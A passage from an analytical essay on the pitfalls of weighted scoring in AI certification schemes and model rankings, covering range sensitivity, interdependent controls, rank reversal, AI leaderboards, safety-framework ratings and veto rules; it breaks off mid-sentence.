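Logging gets a small weight here because even the worst provider on the scale logs most sessions. Suppose the owner extends the scale down to providers that log nothing, and each percentage point of coverage is worth the same. The logging swing is then five times as large and worth 100, so its weight rises from 10% to 36%, although logging is no more important than before.

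A control that is only met or unmet needs the same care. The swing from "unmet" to "met" is small if "unmet" usually means that the control is missing from a few systems, and large if it usually means that the control does not exist. A scheme owner who assigns 5, 3 and 1 to "critical", "high" and "low" has not said which of these swings the weights refer to.

### How well people adjust to the range

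In experiments, people adjust their weights less than the theory requires when an attribute's range changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found this bias with both of the weighting methods it tested. Asking people directly for the ratios between weights gave a larger bias than inferring the weights by regression.

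Their index of range sensitivity is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index averaged 0.34 in their study and ranged from 0.17 to 0.75. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same average.

Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat, people who rated importance directly scored only 0.12 on the index. Swing weighting scored 0.62, and explicit trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78. The drawback of trade-offs was that they gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights responded more to the range than direct ratios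 did. The analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares criteria in pairs, did no better than direct ratios.

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggests that people see no reason to change their weights when the options change because they seem to have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance.

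Monat shows how this can lead to a bad decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 70% and chooses between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer stretches the price scale so that the cheapest car gets 10 and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the most expensive costs only $200 more and is better in every other way. The cheapest still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights with a sensitivity of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weighting.

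Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale at values the buyer considers excellent and terrible, and then using ordinary importance weights. In a test with 42 people and three similar cars, nobody who used this method preferred the cheapest car to the middle one, which cost $100 more and was at least as good otherwise. With swing weights on stretched scales, 14% did. Monat chose cases where stretched scales were likely to fail, so the result doesn't show how often the problem arises.

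Certification schemes already have part of this remedy, because they fix their scales before anyone applies. But a panel can still judge importance with different ranges in mind from the scheme's. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for stated ranges, which is evidence against relying on importance alone. The risk is probably greatest when a scheme's owner revises it. If the owner raises the lowest accepted level of a control and rescales the ratings but leaves the weight unchanged, small differences near the top earn as many points as large ones did before.

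### Complements, substitutes and double counting

No choice of weights makes a weighted sum valid when the value of one control depends on another. *Complements*, for example, are controls that are worth more together than separately. Logs don't stop attacks unless someone reads them, and reviewers need logs to review. If the two together are worth ten points and either alone is worth nothing, no weights fit, because each would have to be zero and they would have to sum to ten. A scheme that gives five points to each gives a provider five points for logs that nobody reads, and switching on logs is usually much cheaper than hiring people to read them.

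HITRUST's maturity levels have this problem within a single requirement, since written instructions earn points even if nobody follows them.

A filter's quality and its coverage are also complements. Morton explains that health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality, rather than adding the two, because extending a life by zero years has no value, however good the health would have been. An excellent filter that covers none of the traffic likewise blocks nothing, but a scheme that adds points for quality and coverage would still give it points for its quality.

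*Substitutes* are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a provider faces 1,000 attacks and has two filters, each of which would stop 900 by itself. If both miss the same 100 attacks, the pair still stops only 900. If they miss attacks independently of each other, the pair stops about 990. If they never miss the same attack, the pair stops all 1,000. A scheme that awards five points per filter gives the provider ten points in all three cases.

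Controls that substitute for each other also violate preferential independence. A provider with no filter may need a filter more than a backup system, but a provider that already has an equivalent filter needs the backup system more.

*Double counting* occurs when several requirements give points for the same strength. Suppose that in the invented scheme with 18 controls, five of the low controls concern passwords, user accounts and permissions, and a single login service meets all five. The service earns five points, as much as a critical control, although the owner never decided that it was critical. A provider without it loses 12.5 percentage points for one gap.

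Owners can check for double counting by looking at how ratings correlate, but a correlation alone doesn't prove it. For example, careful providers tend to have both backups and access controls, so their ratings may correlate, but a scheme should reward both because they prevent different harms. The Green Book supplement recommends removing correlated criteria only when there is a clear causal link between them.

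The owner can fix many of these problems by restructuring the list. "Staff review the logs every day" can replace separate requirements for logs and reviewers, and one requirement for secure logins can replace five. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame almost all failures of independence on badly chosen criteria. That view seems too optimistic for security controls, since attackers look for any combination of open gaps. The owner could instead keep the list and add a correction for each pair of controls, but 18 controls make 153 pairs, and some dependencies involve three or more controls.

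### Barriers on one route

Adding is exactly right in one important case. Suppose there is only one route to a harm, with several barriers along it, and the harm happens only if every barrier fails. Without barriers, the harm would happen $\lambda$ times a year. Barrier $i$ lets through a fraction $f_i$ of the attempts that reach it, and this fraction doesn't depend on the other barriers. The remaining number of harmful events a year is

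$$R = \lambda \prod_i f_i.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\lambda}{R} = \sum_i \log_{10}\frac{1}{f_i}.$$

A barrier that lets through one attempt in ten therefore scores one point, and one that lets through one in a thousand scores three. Barriers totaling four points reduce the harm by a factor of 10,000. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the same relationship in physics, where scientists conventionally multiply two measurements but could equally well add their logarithms.

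An assessor could in principle test how much each barrier lets through, so these weights aren't a matter of opinion. Each extra point in the total removes 90% of the remaining risk, so each point prevents fewer events than the one before. If one event a year would occur without barriers, the first point prevents 0.9 events a year and the second prevents 0.09.

The formula also implies that partial coverage should earn much less than most schemes would give it. If a tenfold barrier covers half the attempts, it lets through 55% of them overall, which is worth 0.26 points instead of half a point. A thousandfold barrier that covers 90% of attempts lets through just over 10%, so it earns one point out of three. Under HITRUST's rubric, 90% coverage earns full marks. The better the barrier, the more a small gap in coverage lowers its score, and an attacker who can find the gap will reduce the barrier's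 value further.

### Several routes to harm

Most AI systems can cause harm in more than one way. An attacker might trick an agent with instructions hidden in a web page, for example, or steal an employee's password. Barriers on the same route multiply, but the risks from separate routes add:

$$R = \sum_j \lambda_j \prod_{i \in j} f_i,$$

where $j$ stands for a route and the product covers the barriers on that route.

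Suppose there are two routes, each of which would cause one harmful event a year without barriers. Each barrier cuts the rate of harmful events on its route by a factor of ten and is worth one point.

| Barriers on route 1 | Barriers on route 2 | Total points | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The first three providers have the same total, but the first has fifty times as many harmful events as the third. The fourth has half as many points as the first and a fifth as many harmful events. With a pass mark of three points, the scheme would certify the first and refuse the fourth.

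More barriers on route 1 can't help the first provider, because the open route alone causes one event a year. In general, the weakest route accounts for at least half of the risk if there are two routes, and at least a tenth if there are ten. Preferential independence fails here because the best place for the next barrier depends on where the others are. HITRUST's average has the same problem, because it doesn't reflect which threats the missing controls address.

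The owner can still get a valid measure by adding the points within each route, converting each route's total back into expected events, and adding those. If harm is worse on some routes than others, the owner can multiply each route's expected events by the severity of the harm before adding them. This method requires an estimate of how often each route would cause harm without barriers, which schemes rarely include. The owner also has to know all the routes, and a missing route could cause more harm than all the listed ones together.

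Deliberate attackers complicate the calculation because they can change routes. If everyone who would have attacked the first provider through route 1 switches to route 2, the provider suffers two events a year, as many as it would with no barriers.

### When barriers fail together

The sum of logarithms is also valid only if the barriers fail independently. Two filters built on the same AI model may miss the same attacks, and one stolen administrator password may let an attacker switch off every barrier.

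A small shared cause of failure can make most of the extra points worthless. Suppose each barrier still lets through 10% of attempts, but a common cause disables all the barriers on the route for 1% of attempts, and the barriers otherwise fail independently.

| Barriers on the route | Attempts that get through if all failures are independent | Attempts that get through with the shared cause | Points actually earned |
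|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 1.97 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00 |

With four barriers, about 100 times as many attempts get through as the scheme's four points suggest. The third barrier adds only 0.23 points and the fourth adds 0.03, because at least 1% of attempts get through however many barriers there are.

An assessor who tests each barrier separately can't detect this, since each one does stop 90% of attempts. The assessor would have to test the barriers together, or ask what single event could disable several of them, such as a fault in a shared model or an outage at a shared supplier. The provider with four barriers could reduce its risk far more by removing shared causes than by adding a fifth barrier. Cutting the shared cause from 1% of attempts to 0.1% would reduce its risk about ninefold, but a scheme that scores each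 barrier separately would award no points for this.

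## Can the verdict change when the system has not?

A weighted total can change for reasons unrelated to the applicant, even if it reflects the applicant's controls well. In some scoring methods, adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. Decision analysts call this *rank reversal*.

The best-known case involves the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Users compare options in pairs on each criterion, and the method turns the comparisons into scores. It then divides each score by the sum of all the options' scores on that criterion, and takes a weighted average of each option's results across the criteria.

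The trouble with this division was the subject of a three-page article by Belton and Gear (1983), *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. Their example has three criteria of equal weight:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total with three options | Total after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
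| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

B leads at first, but A leads once an exact copy of B is added to the list, even though the copy adds no information about A or B. With three options, the scores on criteria 1 and 2 each add up to 11, so a point is worth the same on both. The copy adds nine points to criterion 1 and only one to criterion 2, which raises the sums to 20 and 12. Although the user has not changed the weights, dividing by these sums makes a point on criterion 1, where B is strong, worth only 60% as much as a point on criterion 2, where A is strong. Without the division, B would have 19 points and A 18, however many copies of B were on the list.

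### Was the reversal a mistake?

Saaty argued that such a reversal can be legitimate, because people's preferences may depend on what else is available. A collector may want a rare stamp less after learning that thousands exist. *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 papers on the dispute, 99 of them about AHP, and reports that Saaty also considered reversals uncommon and not necessarily a sign of a faulty decision. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users must work out which situations it suits.

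A control's scarcity doesn't seem to give a certifier any reason to change its verdict, since a provider's controls protect its buyers just as well after a competitor installs the same ones.

James Dyer argued in 1990 that the weights and the scores must refer to the same range of values, as they do in swing weighting. To keep B ahead of A after the copy is added, the user would have to change the three weights from a third each to about 41%, 25% and 34%. Saaty and others disputed Dyer's argument, and Dyer replied that they had misunderstood it. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes a similar repair, which links the weights to the normalisation.

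Saaty later offered an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of the sum. A copy can't change the best score, so B stays ahead. But a new option that sets a new best score can still cause a reversal. Suppose option D scores twice as high as B on criterion 1 and scores 1 on the other two. If the weights stay equal, B's lead of 0.70 to 0.67 becomes a deficit of 0.54 to 0.65, even though D scores only 0.41, below both. Belton and Gear had proposed the same kind of division in 1983. Saaty and Luis Vargas objected that it could also reverse ranks, and Belton and Gear replied that the user was supposed to adjust the weights.

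Multiplying the scores avoids the problem, as Barzilai and Golany showed in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*. The product of A's scores is 72 and B's is 81. Dividing every system's score on a criterion by the same number reduces both products in the same proportion, so adding another system cannot change their order. A certification scheme would have to change its ratings to use this method, because a single zero would make the whole product zero.

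### Distances and pairwise contests

TOPSIS has the same fault as AHP. It ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary ideal, which combines the best value found on each criterion, and how far they are from an imaginary worst case. Adding an option with an extreme value moves these two points, which changes the distances of all the other options. It also changes the normalisation, which some researchers consider the main cause of the fault. One repair adds two fictitious options with the best and worst possible values, so that the two points stay fixed.

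The ELECTRE methods compare options in pairs and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to call one at least as good as the other. These contests can go round in a circle or have no winner, so the final ranking depends on how the method resolves the whole set of results, and one changed option can disturb it. Aires and Ferreira describe a 2008 study by Wang and Triantaphyllou that tested ten published decisions. In six of them, replacing an option that had not won with a worse one changed the winner. José Figueira and Bernard Roy, who created ELECTRE, replied that such results show the methods' limits but don't invalidate them, because the methods never assumed that preferences must be transitive. (A related method, ELECTRE TRI, compares each option with fixed profiles instead of with other options.)

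A weighted total on fixed scales avoids this problem because it depends only on the applicant's own ratings and the scheme's weights. If the pass mark is also fixed, other applicants cannot affect the verdict. HITRUST, for example, could certify many identical providers without changing any applicant's average. Belton and Gear's objection therefore applies only to schemes that grade applicants against their peers or a reference model.

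### AI grades that depend on other models

Such grades exist for AI. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chatbot prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as weapons and self-harm, and counts the responses that violate its standard. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, version 1.0 compares this count with the count for a reference system, which combines two of the best-scoring small models with public weights. A chatbot gets "Good" if it has between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" if it has fewer, "Fair" if it has more, up to three times as many, and "Poor" above that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, of less than 0.1% violating responses.

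A chatbot with violations in 2% of its responses is graded "Very Good" if the reference system's rate is 5%, "Good" if it is 2%, "Fair" if it is 1% and "Poor" if it is 0.5%. If MLCommons rebuilt the reference from safer models, an unchanged chatbot could drop two grades. That may be reasonable for a benchmark that aims to show what is currently competitive. But a certificate that required "Good" would have a pass mark that moved with the market, and buyers could not tell from it how often the chatbot misbehaves.

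Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Differences between models' scores are meaningful, but a single score means nothing by itself. A pass mark on such a scale would amount to requiring that a system be at least as capable as some chosen model.

Rankings of AI models can change in the same way as Belton and Gear's. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging their places for accuracy, speed and length of answer. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place for speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. The researchers found flips like this in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Deciding each pair of models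 by a majority of the three measures would prevent these flips, because adding a third model doesn't affect how two others compare. But majorities can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and searches over sets of three measures found such cycles in 51 subjects.

A model's rank on a vote-based leaderboard can also change when the model has not. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They found that including or excluding one family of models could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Having fewer votes explains only part of this movement. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a very small share of the votes can change which models are at the top.

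Other rankings hardly change when the scores are combined differently. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building data dashboards, and three ways of combining the results give the same order. Giving every topic equal weight swaps only two models whose scores were already too close to separate. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks with nine measures. Rebalancing those measures, or taking the median instead of the mean, gives a rank correlation of 0.974 with the original order, which corresponds to one swapped pair out of 78.

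Adding tasks can make a ranking steadier if the tasks are different enough. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) projects that a ranking of AI agents would have a reliability of about 0.44 if its tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks came from nine. The models that change places easily are those that are nearly tied. Similarly, a certifier's verdict can easily change for applicants close to the pass mark, and fixing the scales does not prevent this.

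### Requirements that do not apply

Applicant B fails the invented 18-control scheme with 31 of 40 points. Suppose the assessor rules that two of the nine low controls it lacks are not applicable and removes them from the calculation. B then has 31 of 38 points, or 81.6%, and passes with the same controls as before.

The ruling may well be right, in which case the first verdict was wrong. A system without user accounts doesn't need a password rule, so B should not lose points for lacking one. But the applicant has a strong incentive to seek exclusions, and only for controls it lacks. If the assessor instead excluded the one low control that B meets, B's score would drop to 30 of 39 points, or 76.9%.

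It's easy to work out what such a ruling is worth. Let $E$ be the points earned, $M$ the maximum, $p$ the pass mark and $n$ the points excluded for unmet controls. The applicant passes if

$$\frac{E}{M-n} \ge p, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad E + pn \ge pM.$$

Excluding one point therefore helps as much as earning $p$ points, or 0.8 in this scheme. B can get the point it lacks by fixing one low control or by persuading the assessor to exclude two, and persuasion may be easier.

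The verdict can also depend on whether a scheme counts a control that doesn't apply as met or leaves it out of the total. If the assessor ruled that a single one-point control did not apply to B, counting it as met would give B 32 of 40 points, a pass at exactly 80%. Leaving it out would give B 31 of 39 points, a fail at 79.5%. Ruling that a critical control doesn't apply can change the score much more. If the assessor ruled that testing before release did not apply to Applicant A, A's score would rise from 87.5% to 100%.

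HITRUST makes the same kind of decision on a larger scale when it tailors its AI requirements to each system. A buyer can't judge a score without knowing which requirements the assessor left out and why, so a scheme should publish those decisions and the reasons for them with the certificate.

### Splitting, adding and dropping requirements

The result also depends on how a scheme owner divides its subject into requirements. Suppose an editor splits "testing before release" into "have a test plan" and "carry out the tests", without requiring anything new. Both are critical, so each gets a weight of 5, and the maximum rises to 45. A, which has neither, still has 35 points but now fails with 77.8%. B, which has both, now has 36 points and passes with exactly 80%.

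The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, shows the same effect. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models, so the average counted one ability twice. The model with the best average ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

An owner can prevent this by dividing the old weight between the new requirements, so that the two testing requirements get 2.5 each. More generally, the owner can give each subject a fixed share of the total weight and divide that share among the subject's requirements. Removing a requirement can still do harm under this scheme, although splitting one does not.

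Suppose half of the points go to security, split equally between encryption and monitoring, and the other half to governance. Both applicants have full marks for encryption. The first has full marks for monitoring and 60% for governance, and the second has 30% for monitoring and full marks for governance. The first scores 80% and the second 82.5%. The owner then drops encryption because every applicant has it and it no longer distinguishes between them. Monitoring now accounts for all of the security points, so the second applicant falls to 65% while the first stays at 80%.

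The same problem has been studied in AHP since 2002, when Finan and Hurley showed that removing a criterion on which all options are equal can change their order. The usual remedy is to reduce the subject's share when one of its criteria is removed. With security cut to a third of the points and governance raised to two thirds, the applicants score 73.3% and 76.7%, which restores their original order but not their verdicts. Both now fail a pass mark of 80% because they have lost a requirement on which they had full marks.

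New versions of a scheme combine all these changes. If the next version of the 18-control scheme adds four low controls and A has none of them, A drops to 35 of 44 points, or 79.5%, and loses its certificate. If the new version instead retires two low controls that B lacks, B passes with 81.6%, as it did when the assessor excluded them. Some of these changes are improvements, because new controls may address new attacks and a system that was safe enough last year may not be now. But a buyer who sees a provider lose its certificate will assume that the provider got worse. The scheme's owner can avoid this misunderstanding by scoring current holders under both versions and publishing the two results.

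It can also be hard to say whether an AI system has changed. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules. The provider insists it is the same system, while many clinicians want a new assessment. The EU's AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", but according to Ferrario the Act has no test of its own for whether two versions in use at the same time count as the same system.

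Ferrario suggests comparing a system's intended function, the requirements it must meet and its overall level of trustworthiness, which a single number can summarise. A weighted total would be a poor choice for that number. In the 18-control scheme, a provider that added a missing critical control but let five low ones lapse would keep the same total and so count as unchanged.

### The ratings of AI companies' safety frameworks

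*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how much a real ranking depends on its weights. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, rated the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. They set the weights by their own judgement, giving a quarter of the total to each of four dimensions: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

All the scores are low. Anthropic has the highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere has the lowest at 8%. The median is 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the researchers did not expect young policies to meet most of them.

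Readers can use the published scores for each dimension to recalculate the totals with other weights. The next table lists the weights in the order given above.

| Company | 25, 25, 25, 25 (published) | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 40, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 32.1% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32.6% | 34.2% |
| G42 | 24% | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Meta | 21% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20.7% | 21.8% |

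A modest shift of weight towards identifying and analysing risks puts OpenAI first, and a shift towards treating them puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. If all combinations of weights for the four dimensions are equally likely, Anthropic beats OpenAI in 57% of cases and Meta beats Google DeepMind in 67%.

Either Anthropic or OpenAI comes first whatever the weights, because for each of the other ten companies, one of these two scores higher on all four dimensions, or on three with a tie on the fourth. In 33 of the 66 pairs of companies, one company scores at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on some, so no positive weights can reverse their order.

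The weights inside the dimensions also matter. One criterion covers whether a body outside the board oversees decisions about risk. Anthropic scores 75% on it because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI scores 0%. The criterion makes up 2.5% of the total, so it gives Anthropic about 1.9 points, more than Anthropic's published lead. Another criterion with the same weight, on whether the board has a risk committee, gives OpenAI about 1.6 points more than Anthropic. The two companies are best treated as tied.

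Changing what the assessors look at can matter more than changing the weights. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also covers areas such as safety research. In 2024 SaferAI rated everything the companies had published, but now it rates only their formal safety policies. A company's score could have risen or fallen even if the company did nothing, so the difference between its two scores is not evidence of progress or decline.

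### Testing a verdict over all plausible weights

A scheme owner who is unsure of the weights can check a verdict with *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*. The owner chooses a range of plausible weights, and a computer draws thousands of sets from it and calculates the verdict for each. The result is the share of sets under which the applicant passes. Sha and Zhao did something similar with the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that random weights changed the top-ranked model 38% of the time.

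In the 18-control scheme, the calculation is simple enough to do exactly. Set the weight of a low control to 1, and call the weights of a critical and a high control $c$ and $h$. The maximum is $3c + 5h + 10$ points, and an applicant may lose a fifth of it. A loses $c$ points and B loses 9, so

$$\text{A passes if } c \le 2.5h + 5, \qquad \text{B passes if } 3c + 5h \ge 35.$$

The next table gives the results under two assumptions about which weights are plausible. In the first, the owner knows only the order of the classes. The critical weight is fixed, and the other two can be anywhere between zero and that weight, as long as high is above low. In the second, the owner believes a critical control is worth between 5 and 20 low ones and a high control between 2 and 5. All combinations within each range are equally likely.

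| Plausible weights | A passes | B passes | A passes and B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any weights in the right order | 95% | 31% | 69% |
| Critical 5 to 20, high 2 to 5, low 1 | 58% | 93% | 7% |

The scheme's actual verdicts, a pass for A and a fail for B, hold for 69% of the weights under the first assumption and 7% under the second. The first assumption is no more neutral than the second, because on average it makes a low control worth a third of a critical one, which favors an applicant with a single critical gap. The analysis replaces a choice of weights with a choice of range, which the scheme's owner must also defend. It tests only the weights, so it cannot show whether the controls should be added together at all.

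The analysis is still useful for deciding which cases need a closer look. An owner could certify applicants that pass under at least 95% of plausible weights, refuse those that pass under less than 5%, and send the rest to a reviewer. A and B would both go to the reviewer under either assumption, though A would only narrowly do so under the first. For A, the reviewer would then have to decide whether one critical control is worth more than five low controls and two and a half high ones combined, which is a more definite question than whether 87.5% is a good score.

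## How can a rule stop good scores from hiding a serious failure?

Applicant A passes the 18-control scheme without one of its critical controls because no control in that scheme weighs enough for its absence to be decisive. It's easy to work out how much weight a control would need. Let the weights sum to one, and call the pass mark $t$. An applicant that lacks control $j$ completely and has full marks for everything else scores $1 - w_j$, so it fails only if

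$$1 - w_j < t, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad w_j > 1 - t.$$

With a pass mark of 80%, a complete failure on one control is certain to block certification only if that control has more than 20% of the total weight. A critical control in the scheme has 12.5%, so a system could fail it completely and still pass with a score of 87.5%. At most four controls can each have more than 20%, so an owner with five indispensable controls cannot use weighting alone to ensure that failing any one of them blocks certification.

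The owner of the 18-control scheme could raise the weight of each of its three critical controls from 5 to 13. A would then fail with 79.7%, and B would pass with 85.9%. But the other controls would make up less of the total score, so an applicant could miss four of the five high controls, or all ten low ones, and still pass. Keeping the original weights and raising the pass mark to 88% would also fail A, but it would refuse an applicant whose only gaps were five low controls.

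Partial failures are harder to catch. An applicant with half marks on a control loses only half of its weight, so the control would need more than 40% of the total. In general, an applicant that passes must have a rating on control $j$ of at least

$$r_j \ge 1 - \frac{1-t}{w_j}.$$

If the pass mark is a weighted average of 80%, a system with perfect scores on every other control can pass with only 20% on a control that carries a quarter of the weight, or with zero on one that carries a fifth or less.

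Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a related result about rankings and calls it "compensatory masking". The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where high average accuracy can hide errors in the amounts. Lonkar considers a weighted average of two or more parts, all with positive weights, and treats one part as critical. A system that scores zero on the critical part and full marks on the rest averages $1 - w_j$, where $w_j$ is the critical part's weight. Whatever the weights are, a system with the same modest score on every part can rank below it, despite doing better on the critical part.

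Lonkar concludes that a score may rank systems already found acceptable, but "should not determine feasibility". This goes slightly further than the proof supports, because a pass mark does protect a control that has enough weight. But with dozens of controls, hardly any can have that much weight, so the advice is sound for most certification schemes. The argument is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no data.

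### A failed branch in a passing tree

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a way to monitor AI systems continuously. It combines test results in a tree of weighted scores, in which each branch has its own threshold. Good scores can hide a serious failure in its worked example, a fictitious firm that deploys Microsoft 365 Copilot and an AI agent called PolicyHelper.

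| Part of the tree | Weight | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of sensitive data | 60% | 85.1% | 80% | Pass |
| Prompt injection and abuse of the agent | 40% | 77.0% | 80% | Fail |
| Whole system | – | 81.8% | 80% | "Green with Exceptions" |

The second branch fails mainly because an automated attack succeeded in three of ten attempts. That test has half of the branch's weight and 20% of the total, which is just too little to fail the system on its own. If all ten attacks had succeeded and every other test had been perfect, the system would have scored exactly 80% and still been green. But with the other results as they were, a fourth successful attack would have lowered the total to 79.8%, and the firm would have lost its green status.

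Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can dilute local failures. To address this, they record the failed branch as an exception and require the firm to fix it. This may be enough for a monitoring tool, where managers see the exception as well as the green light, but a buyer who sees only a certificate would not know about the exception.

The tree could be much stricter with the same weights if each branch passed up its verdict instead of its score. Lupo and colleagues describe passing up verdicts in their general description, but their example passes up scores. If the example counted each branch's pass as 1 and fail as 0, the system would score 60% and fail. They have tried the scoring only on this invented firm, so it's unclear how often a real system would be rated green despite a failed branch.

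### Six other rules

The next table applies six alternative rules to A and B. It keeps the original weights and uses 80% wherever a rule needs a pass mark. The three critical controls serve as vetoes, and the three importance classes as areas.

| Rule | Condition for passing | What the ratings must show | A | B | Change that would refuse A and certify B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | $\sum_i w_i r_i \ge t$ | Comparable differences | Pass | Fail | Heavier critical controls |
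| All must pass | $r_i \ge m_i$ for every $i$ | Order | Fail | Fail | Make the low controls optional |
| Lowest rating decides | $\min_i r_i \ge m$ | Order on a common scale | Fail | Fail | Leave out the low controls |
| Weighted geometric mean | $\prod_i r_i^{w_i} \ge t$ | Comparable ratios | Fail | Fail | None without new weights |
| Vetoes, then a total | No veto applies and $\sum_i w_i r_i \ge t$ | Comparable differences | Fail | Fail | Pass mark of 77.5% or less |
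| Minimum for each area | Score of at least $m_a$ in every area $a$ | Comparable differences within an area | Fail | Fail | Minimum of 10% or less for low controls |
| Weighted majority with vetoes | No veto applies and enough weight meets the standard | Order | Fail | Fail | Required majority of 77.5% or less |

A gets no certificate under any of the six alternatives, but at these settings neither does B. An owner who thinks B deserves one has to relax the settings, and the rules differ in how easily and openly the owner can do that.

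### Every control, or the weakest one

Under the strictest rule, an applicant must meet every requirement. This rule needs no weights, and the assessor only has to decide whether each rating reaches its minimum. But each requirement the owner adds is another chance to refuse a sound applicant by mistake.

Letting the lowest rating decide has the same effect when controls are only met or unmet. With graded ratings, this rule can produce an overall grade as well as a pass-or-fail decision, but the ratings must use the same scale. If assessors give "good" more readily for logging than for testing, the lowest rating may only show which control has the strictest scale.

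*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* applies the rule twice, first to the ratings within each stage of a system's life cycle and then to the stages. Its rubric rates 41 subjects, each on both the team's process and the outcome. If these ratings count separately, as they seem to, one "lagging" mark among 82 is enough to give the whole system the second-lowest of four grades, meaning it falls short of baseline industry expectations.

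A team earns a "lagging" mark if it has no plan for what to do when its model causes harm, or if it hasn't documented its deployment decisions anywhere accessible. Either gap alone leads to the same overall grade as forty such gaps would. The grade therefore can't hide a serious failure, but it can make a minor one look serious. The rule is also poor at showing progress, because the grade won't improve until the team has fixed every subject at the lowest level.

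The research team tried the method on two systems: a document-tagging tool that a company had already retired and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The team interviewed 11 people but collected no information on outcomes, such as the data or the model's performance. Six experts who saw a ten-minute presentation mostly found the method comprehensive. Neither exercise compared the weakest-stage rule with another way of combining the ratings.

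A rule based on the lowest rating also depends on how the assessor treats missing evidence. In the third-party method, the whole system gets the lowest grade if the assessor can't rate a subject for lack of access. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its panel of language models reads a description of an AI project and places the project on a nine-level maturity scale. Unclear rights to the data, for example, limit the level however advanced the experiments are, but there is no such limit if the description doesn't mention data rights.

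That may be reasonable for the graduate theses Vasquez and colleagues tried the tool on, since a student may have had no reason to discuss the law. But in certification, it would reward applicants for leaving out bad news.

### Multiplying instead of adding

A weighted geometric mean multiplies the ratings, each raised to the power of its weight. A very low rating pulls the result down more than it would pull down a sum. With a pass mark of 80%, a single poor rating is enough to fail an otherwise perfect applicant if

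$$r_j < t^{1/w_j}.$$

The geometric mean gives every control a kind of veto, at a level that depends on its weight. In the 18-control scheme, the veto applies to any rating below 17% for a critical control, 5% for a high control, and about 0.01% for a low one.

To be multiplied, the ratings must have meaningful ratios and a true zero, as with the engineers' risk priority number. But if "unmet" counts as zero, any unmet control makes the whole score zero, so the rule amounts to requiring every control.

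Designers often avoid this by replacing zero with a small positive number, $\varepsilon$. If all controls are either met or unmet, the geometric mean is then

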